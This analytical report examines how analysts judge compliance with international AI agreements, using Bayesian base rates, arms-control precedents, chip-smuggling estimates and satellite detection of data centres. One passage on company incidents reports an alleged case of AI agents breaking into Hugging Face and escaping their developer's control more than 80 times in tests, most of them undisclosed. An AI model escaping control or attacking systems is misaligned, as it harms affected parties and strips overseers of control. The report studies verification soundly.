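# Judging compliance with AI agreements: why analysts are likely to err, and which errors cost most

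## What a compliance judgment about AI involves, and the two ways it can be wrong

A compliance judgment is a conclusion, with a stated probability, about whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Governments have long made such judgments about nuclear, chemical and missile agreements, usually from partial evidence such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages, trade records and, occasionally, defectors' accounts. An agreement that limited the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would require the same kind of judgment about computers and the people who program them.

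A compliance judgment can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a judgment that a party has violated the agreement when it has not, such as the American finding in 2002 that Iraq held banned weapons. A missed violation is a failure to conclude that a party is violating the agreement when it is. How easily either error happens depends partly on what the agreement restricts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying, and argues that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on it.

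### What an agreement would count

Developers produce an AI model in a training run, a computation that adjusts the model's hundreds of billions or trillions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Further training that substantially improves an existing model also counts as a training run. Inference means running a finished model to get answers from it, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. The same specialised chips can do both training and inference, which makes an analyst's job much harder.

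The size of a training run is the number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, that computers perform during it. People write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and 10^27 is ten times as many. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of the hardware. Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

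At its rated speed, an H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take one chip 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, and ten thousand chips nearly four months. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW), according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so ten thousand would cost about $300 million. Runs of this size need large buildings, heavy power lines and a lot of money, which is the main reason people think outsiders could police them.

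### What governments have agreed, and what researchers have proposed

As of December 2026, no agreement in force caps the size of a training run or requires one government to declare its training runs to another. Most of what exists so far is discussion, some of it between heads of state.

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also gives the November date and reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence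 Dialogue". The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November, the public statements still did not make clear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control because they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and might prevent an accidental escalation. A government can be unhelpful in a dialogue or slow to use an incident channel, but it can hardly violate either in a way that an intelligence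 agency could establish.

The November statement on military AI comes closer to a rule. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain two different rules, one covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and the other only a "major military operation". A drone that picked its own target in a skirmish might break the first rule but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. There is a precedent from 2024, when the two countries agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear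 weapons, again without any means of checking compliance.

Even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made serious efforts. They were much gloomier about verifying detailed regulation of mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive domains such as weapons. The leaders have so far reached an understanding on a subject near the hard end of that range, but none on the size of training runs, which would be easier to verify.

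A wider group has signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil-society groups. Others can still sign, but neither the United States nor China was on the list. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and that the French group CeSIA objected that the text is too weak. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so it too gives an analyst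 little to test.

Researchers have been far more specific. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set a compute threshold, a quantity of FLOP above which an agreement requires declaration, monitoring or a ban. The four, all from 2025, are the draft by Scher and colleagues, the "pause button" plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

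| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The loosest proposed ban allows training runs a thousand times as large as the strictest does. Some proposals also limit other quantities. Scher and colleagues would ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would cap hardware speed at 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^20 FLOP/s. None of these limits is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

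### Who would judge

Their draft describes who would judge compliance. An Executive Council, at first consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Member states' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for chips by tracing supply chains, monitoring power consumption, protecting whistleblowers and demanding inspections at short notice. The draft also specifically allows the United States and China to verify compliance independently, since each would want to judge it by its own standards.

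A national agency, a joint body and a head of government would see different evidence, so two of them could disagree about the same building without either being careless. An agency may have intercepted messages or a human source that it would lose by revealing them. Inspectors from a joint body can examine the chips in person, but only where a party lets them in. Political leaders get a page or two of summary, which they have to weigh against a trade negotiation or an election.

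Collecting signals is a different job from concluding that there is a violation. A collector establishes that a building exists, that it gives off heat, or that a shipment of chips never reached its stated buyer. To conclude that there is a violation, someone has to decide what the building is for, what the chips were doing, how large the computation was and whether the text of the agreement covers it. They also have to decide who was responsible. A company might have hidden the training of a model from its own government, and the agreement may or may not hold the government answerable.

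Published work covers collecting evidence in much more depth than judging it, which is the step that went wrong with Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten found a single source that lists up to a hundred verification measures. Their own analysis stops at detection, which is reasonable for a technical paper, and they leave open who would run the system, what would trigger a response and how the parties would settle a dispute.

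### How a probability becomes an error

A single outcome does not refute a judgment stated as a probability. An analyst who gives a violation a 20% chance is not wrong merely because the violation turns out to be real, since about a fifth of the cases given that probability should be violations. A false alarm or missed violation occurs when someone turns the probability into a yes-or-no decision, by making an accusation or closing the case.

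Suppose a government accuses whenever the probability passes 50%. If it raises the bar to 90%, it will make fewer false accusations and let more violators go. Lowering the bar does the reverse. Moving the bar only exchanges one error for the other. To have fewer of both, a government needs better evidence or analysts who read the evidence better, and the second is where the known failures of intelligence analysis come in. Four of them matter most for AI:

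- Neglect of base rates. A base rate is how often something occurs in a relevant population, before any evidence about the case at hand. Analysts neglect it when they judge a case only by how well the evidence fits a story. Bayes's rule is the standard way of combining the two.
- Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and crediting evidence for what one already believes and explaining away the rest.
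- Mirror-imaging, the assumption that another government reasons as one's own would in its position.
- Reading missing evidence as proof of concealment. Inspectors find nothing, and the analyst concludes that the other side is good at hiding. It is hard to argue anyone out of this, because an innocent party and a skilled cheat can both leave nothing to find.

### Why AI sharpens these failures

None of the four is peculiar to AI, but five features of the technology make them more likely or harder to catch.

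No agreement has ever capped AI training, so analysts have no past violations to count. They are tempted to rely instead on a general feeling about the other government, which changes with the news.

AI computing is also dual-use, meaning that the same chips can do permitted and prohibited work. In the scheme of Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts with telling inference from training, and they expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to the chips to do this reliably. An analyst who can see only the outside of the building has evidence that fits either permitted or prohibited work, so the judgment depends mostly on what the analyst already believed.

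Koopmanschap and Barten describe two trends that would weaken a fixed rule over time. Better algorithms reduce the computing a dangerous capability requires, so the threshold has to fall to keep covering it. Better hardware, and training methods that pass less data between machines, let the same computation fit into smaller or scattered sites. An analyst who learned some years ago what a big training run looks like may keep searching for that and take its absence as evidence of compliance.

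Few people can assess a suspected AI project in detail. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Qualified assessors presumably come from much the same pool, and AI companies compete for them. An agency that borrows experts from its own country's laboratories will probably also adopt their idea of a sensible project, which can easily lead to mirror-imaging.

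The fifth feature is that outsiders cannot observe a training run and have to infer it. Unlike a nuclear test, which shakes the ground, a training run only warms the building it happens in. Analysts estimate its size from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how efficiently. With a covert project, meaning AI development that a party hides from the others in breach of the agreement, every one of those figures may be a guess, and analysts can always suppose that a missing figure is missing on purpose. Harack and colleagues describe a solution in which states install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a mutually verified facility that can check sensitive records without exposing them. These measures would not help with an undeclared building.

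### The example case

In a hypothetical case, an agreement requires its parties to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. Satellite screening flags an undeclared 20 MW building on one party's territory. The building has drawn steady power for 90 days.

The rule here is milder than any in the table, since it requires only a declaration, and only at ten times the size at which Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would already require a licence. A party violates it only if a training run above 10^26 FLOP took place and the party did not declare it. The agreement does not require anyone to declare buildings, so the missing paperwork is not a breach, and neither is the electricity. The analyst's job would be easier under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which forbids more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, because proof that the chips were there would be enough. In the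 invented case, the analyst has to infer from the hardware what it was used for.

It is unclear from the building's size whether the violation could have happened there. At 10 MW for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, 20 MW would supply about 20,000 of them, worth roughly $600 million at 2025 prices. At full rated speed, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, and at half of it the job would take about 116 days, longer than the building has been running. Newer chips do more computing for the same power, so they could finish sooner.

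The building may also have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten list other users whose demand for power is just as flat, such as cryptocurrency mines, buildings full of refrigeration equipment, telephone exchanges, and factories that run around the clock. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. If the building does hold AI chips, the party could be using them to answer chatbot queries or to train several models that each stay below the threshold. The agreement lets the party do either without telling anyone.

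If the analyst reports a violation and the building is a cryptocurrency mine, the report is a false alarm against a party that kept its word. That party could then face the responses that Scher and colleagues foresee, which begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans and can go as far as action to disrupt the project. If the analyst instead classifies the site as ordinary industry and it holds a training run above 10^26 FLOP, the analyst has missed a violation. By then the violator has already used at least 90 days of its breakout time, the time it needs to get from the decision to cheat to the prohibited capability.

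## Choosing a starting probability when no violation has been recorded

Satellite screening has flagged the 20 MW building in the example case, and the analyst has to estimate how likely it is that an undeclared training run above 10^26 FLOP took place inside. That probability depends on both the flag and how common violations are among buildings of this kind, and nobody has a record of AI violations from which to estimate how common they are. If two competent analysts disagree about this site, it will probably be mainly because they chose different starting probabilities.

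### What a flag is worth

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 1 in 10 becomes odds of 1 to 9. In that form the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence are the analyst's starting probability of a violation divided by the starting probability of no violation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is a violation divided by its probability if there is none. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the evidence. The probability of a violation is then those odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 2 to 1 give a probability of 2/3, or 67%.

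Suppose the screen flags 90% of the buildings that contain a violation and 5% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

| Starting probability | Odds before the flag | Odds after the flag | Probability after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 18 to 999 | about 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 18 to 99 | about 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 18 to 9 | about 67% |

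If 100 of 10,000 comparable buildings hide a violation, the screen flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged buildings, or about 15%, actually hide a violation.

The evidence is identical in all three rows. A government that accuses whenever the probability passes 50% would accuse only in the last row, and the difference comes entirely from the starting probability assumed before the satellite passed over. With this evidence, the government would accuse whenever the starting probability was above 1 in 19, a little over 5%.

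The 90% detection rate is itself uncertain, because an agency has no set of known covert AI sites on which to test its screen. It can measure how often the screen flags innocent buildings, since there are plenty of those to test.

### What zero violations can show

Analysts usually take a starting probability from a base rate, but none exists for AI, because without a binding limit there are no breaches to count and no rulings on them. Even after an agreement had run for some years, the count would include only detected violations. If 1% of parties cheat and inspectors catch all of them, the record looks the same as if 10% cheat and inspectors catch a tenth of them.

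The rule of succession, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century, is a standard statistical tool for a record with no events in it. It estimates the chance of an event in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of events so far and n is the number of cases. With no events, the estimate is 1/(n + 2). The rule assumes that the cases are alike and independent, and that every possible rate was equally likely before the first case.

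The rule of three instead sets an upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

| Cases with no violation | Estimate for the next case | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 10 | 8% | 26% |
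| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

(For ten cases the 3/n shortcut would give 30%, so the table has the exact figure.)

AI agreements belong in the top row. Their record shows zero violations in zero cases, so it puts no limit on the violation rate. The 50% in that row only restates the assumption that all rates were equally likely. An analyst who took it at face value and then saw the flag would report a 95% probability of a violation, almost all of which would come from that assumption rather than from evidence.

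Imperfect detection also raises the limits further down the table. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, a hundred clean cases cap the true rate at about 12% instead of 3%. A hundred years of treaty membership also aren't a hundred independent cases when they belong to the same few governments.

### Borrowing from nuclear arms control

An analyst with no recorded violations to work from has to take a starting rate from other cases. This raises the reference-class problem, because any case belongs to many populations with different rates, and nothing in the case itself determines which population to use.

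Nuclear safeguards have the longest record. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits nearly every state not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear facilities. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how often this system and others missed violations, up to about the end of 2022. No state acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member of the treaty; North Korea announced its withdrawal before acquiring them. But seven members pursued them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia.

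The same seven countries give different violation rates depending on which states are counted and over what period. Nonproliferation treaties bind all but ten of the world's states to stay non-nuclear. That leaves about 185, so roughly 4% of them tried to build a bomb over five decades. Many of the 185 could not have built one even if they had wanted to. Baker says only that dozens have nuclear facilities; if the number is 50, the rate is 14%. Across all 185 states, the rate per state per year is about 1 in 1,300, or somewhat higher because many states joined late.

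A fourth, still lower figure comes from declared facilities under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection agreement. Baker found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from such a facility. The IAEA now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University. With 1,300 facilities and no diversions, the rule of three caps the rate at about 0.2% per facility. But states that cheated avoided the facilities that inspectors visited. Inspectors working under the standard agreement missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. North Korea was the exception, because their early measurements revealed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted.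 The flagged building in the example case is undeclared, so the record of declared facilities is the wrong basis for its starting probability.

From the late 1990s the IAEA added stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors into many more places at 24 hours' notice. Baker identifies only one state, Iran, as having pursued a weapon while applying both kinds of agreement, and inspectors did detect undeclared activities there. This record is good but short. In 2021, 132 states had both agreements in force, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared materials or activities. Professional inspectors with legal access could not yet rule out cheating in almost half of these states, so an analyst judging compliance with an AI agreement from a satellite image should be reluctant to choose a starting probability of zero.

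Nuclear cases differ from AI cases in two important ways. First, states generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, as Baker notes, so finding a hidden one is strong evidence of cheating. An undeclared 20 MW building may have many ordinary uses and breaks no rule. Second, the count of nuclear cheats is probably more complete than a count of AI cheats would be. A state that wants its bomb to deter others has to let them know about it, and new leaders have often exposed their predecessors' programmes. A covert AI project could benefit a state's research or cyber-operations for years without anyone announcing it.

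The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow look more like the agreement people usually imagine for AI, in which two rivals monitor each other. Baker examined the three that had extensive verification: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, and START I and New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Across them he found one government allegation of a serious secret violation. In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Development had begun about five years earlier, although the missile may not have been identifiable as a violation until late in its testing.

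One allegation across three treaties with two parties each gives a rate of 1 in 6, or 17%, which is a little under 1% per party for each year the treaties operated. The numerator is also debatable. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats Russia's refusal of New START inspections, which the United States formally reported in January 2023, as non-compliance. Baker does not count the breakdown of New START as subtle circumvention, because Russia acted openly. An analyst should leave out the New START case when estimating the chance of a hidden training run, but include it when estimating whether an AI agreement will survive.

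Missiles are also much easier to verify than training runs. Inspectors counted them and measured their length, and a new type has to be flight-tested before anyone can rely on it. Nuclear test bans have an even cleaner record, for a similar reason. The international sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, and the one prominent suspected violation, a possible explosion in 1979 known as the Vela incident, predates the network. Parties may have rarely violated rules like these because they expected to get caught, in which case the low violation rate would not carry over to a rule that is hard to police.

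### Biological and chemical weapons

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, measures that difference. It scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for how intensively the parties verified them, based on factors such as how far inspectors could go and whether a state could refuse them. START I scored 58.69, New START 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The team chose the weights, but no plausible weighting would eliminate so large a gap.

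The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while a party to it, and the world learned of this from defectors. An analyst who had started from the clean official record would have been badly wrong about one of the two most important members. Biological weapons work is also a closer comparison for AI than missiles are, because the same equipment can be used for medicine or weapons and fits in a modest building. However, the chips and power needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP should leave more traces than a fermentation tank does.

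The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and 193 member states. After Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, the other members suspended some of its rights. That case began with the use of the weapons, which leaves victims and samples. But a government could use a prohibited AI model for a long time before anyone could tell which training run had produced it.

Neither convention gives a trustworthy rate. Wasil and colleagues describe an instance or accusation of non-compliance for each of the five arrangements they studied, but they were looking for one in each. Treating their case studies as a sample would wrongly suggest that every arms control agreement fails.

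### Smuggled AI chips

Export controls are the closest thing to a binding rule on AI hardware, and people certainly break them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and converted the CNAS figure and one from the newsletter ChinaTalk into the same unit.

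| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The medians agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI modelled part of its own on the CNAS method. The ranges show the uncertainty better than the medians do, and the top of the CNAS range is 46 times the bottom.

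Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling that nobody has noticed. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports about chips missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25%. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), so the smuggling reference class itself relies on other reference classes. Epoch AI cross-checked the total with a separate estimate from the Chinese resale market, which was somewhat higher. Trade statistics also suggest unnoticed smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while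 Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing capacity. It would be a mistake to use that share as the starting probability in the example case. The smugglers were mostly brokers and shell companies working for profit. They broke an American rule that China never agreed to, and selling the chips inside China is legal. They hid the movement of hardware, and a smuggled chip may be used only to answer chatbot queries. The estimates do refute one argument for a very low starting probability, that nobody could assemble the hardware unnoticed, since the median quantity would fill 33 buildings like the flagged one.

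### Disputes over AI companies' promises

The only record directly about AI development concerns companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), one purpose of the law is to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

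The first public allegation came within weeks, in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and conceded that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

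By September, the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the new complaint, which alleges that OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but had not published these tiers for its major releases since May. OpenAI said it was confident it complied.

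Similar disputes have arisen over the voluntary commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that sixty lawmakers accused the company of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling them. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's survey by Gallagher, describes a case involving a numerical limit. xAI had said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not cover a coding model.

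Gallagher accuses three of four leading companies (Google, OpenAI and xAI) of breaking their own rules and the fourth, Anthropic, of loosening its rules instead. The violation rate is 75% if allegations count, but zero if only rulings by a court or regulator do. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, has reason to read the rules strictly, the companies have reason to read them loosely, and no independent body decides whether a company has complied before a release.

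Serious events can also fall outside the count. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The complaint, as Xinhua describes it in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that the company admitted to investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, and that it had made only 27 of these cases public. If that is right, outsiders could count at most a third of them. California's emergency office will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of critical incidents by 1 January 2027, the National Law Review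 notes.

This record is a poor guide to covert state projects, because the companies wrote their own rules and could change them, and the disputed releases were public. It is more useful for showing what kind of violation to expect. In nearly every dispute, the parties largely agreed on the facts and disagreed about what the text meant. An agreement between governments that defined a training run loosely would probably lead to many more such disputes than secret facilities.

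### How analysts fill the gap

Few analysts will work through these difficulties. Most will use the first number that comes to mind, which often reflects the most vivid precedent. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. That failure was still the case people remembered in 2002, and it probably made a high starting probability seem prudent. For AI, the most vivid case may be the attack on Hugging Face, which has no bearing on whether governments hide training runs.

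A rival's reputation is another common substitute. It is informative, but less than it seems. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty while certifying each year that Russia was complying with New START, although its reputation was the same in both cases. Analysts tend to use reputation twice, first to set the starting probability and again to read ambiguous evidence in the worst light. They also pick the episodes that suit their view, and even the record of an episode can be disputed, as it is for the 2015 US–China cyber agreement.

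Starting probabilities near 0% or 100% do the most harm because evidence can hardly change them. Zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio remain zero, so an analyst who regards cheating as unthinkable will explain away every flag. Near-certainty that cheating is occurring is almost as harmful. If the screen does not flag a building, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.95, or about 0.11. An analyst who started at 10% should then drop to about 1%, but one who started at 99% would still be at 91% and would be tempted to attribute the clean result to good concealment.

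### Working with a range

The best available remedy is to use several reference classes and carry the whole range through the calculation. That takes one conversion, because most of the historical rates describe governments while the flag concerns a building. Suppose that a cheating party would hide one site, and that the screen covers a certain number of comparable buildings on its territory. The starting probability for each building is the chance that the party cheats divided by the number of buildings. After a flag, the example case then looks like this:

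| Chance that the party has a hidden site | 10 comparable buildings | 100 comparable buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 15% | 2% |
| 100% | 67% | 15% |

The 1% row is near the yearly rate for the missile treaties and the rate for states under Additional Protocols. The 10% row falls among the NPT and missile figures that cover whole decades. The bottom row is a useful extreme, though nothing in arms control justifies it. Even an analyst who knew that the party was cheating should give this building only a 15% chance of being the site if a hundred others resembled it. Suspicion of a government should raise suspicion of a particular building much less than people tend to assume. An agency can also count the similar buildings, while it has no such way to measure the other side's honesty.

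For the building in the example, a starting probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 is defensible. The report to political leaders should state this range and the reference classes used to set it. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of a covert project could be included as another source. The agency should fix the range before the screening results arrive, because afterwards everyone will know which starting probability yields the answer they want.

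The analyst then checks whether the conclusion holds at both ends of the range. The probability of a violation is 2% at the low end and 67% at the high end, so the analyst can conclude neither that the party has violated the agreement nor that the site is innocent. Across the whole range, the flag justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

The same arithmetic shows how strong further evidence would have to be to bring an analyst to 90%. An analyst who started at 1 in 10 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, one who started at 1 in 100 needs about 50, and one who started at 1 in 1,000 needs about 500. Chips and operating logs obtained by an inspector might be strong enough to bring all three analysts to similar conclusions. A second satellite picture of the same warm roof would add very little, because any innocent cause of the heat in the first picture would also explain the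 heat in the second.

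## Searching for undeclared data centres and missing chips

A screen that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags only 5% of innocent buildings is hard to build. How close real search methods come to those rates depends mostly on the size of the site. The 20 MW building in the example case is not far above the size at which these methods start to fail.

### What shows from outside

Computers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, which has to leave the building. Cooling equipment is therefore usually the best outward sign of a data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the chillers on large sites as hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this sign weakens as a site gets smaller.

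| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Data centres worldwide with at least that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A 10,000-chip site needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers looks unusual beside such a small building. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

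Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. A utility can see a flat load of 10 MW, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories have one too. It can't pick out a flat load of 0.1 MW among millions of mid-size American customers. The records also help only if the utility hands them over, which a rival government's utility is unlikely to do.

A violator can avoid the utility by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. They think a state might be able to power even a site of that size covertly, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Gas turbines are a more common choice, but satellites can see their exhaust stacks.

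The remaining technical methods are weaker as search tools. Intercepting network traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors can help detect underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby, so analysts must already suspect the site.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that unconcealed sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The example building could hold about 20,000, so analysts would probably spot it in satellite images if its owners hadn't disguised it, but might miss it if they had.

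Small sites matter more under stricter compute limits. At full rated speed, 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 12 days to reach 10^24, the threshold in the strictest ban researchers have proposed. A search that cannot find sites below 10 MW could therefore be good enough for the agreement in the example case, unless a violator splits the run between small sites. It could be far too weak for a much stricter agreement.

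### How solid the 10 MW figure is

The 10 MW figure is based on a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every site above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four small sites are too few to show that the program cannot detect such sites. A program that caught 53% of small sites would still miss all four 5% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites. If there were ten, a perfect score would be compatible with missing about a quarter of large sites in general. They also give no false-positive rate, which is the share of other buildings that the program mistook for data centres, so nobody can calculate how many false leads it would generate. They acknowledge that the figure comes from one open-source analysis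 and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites.

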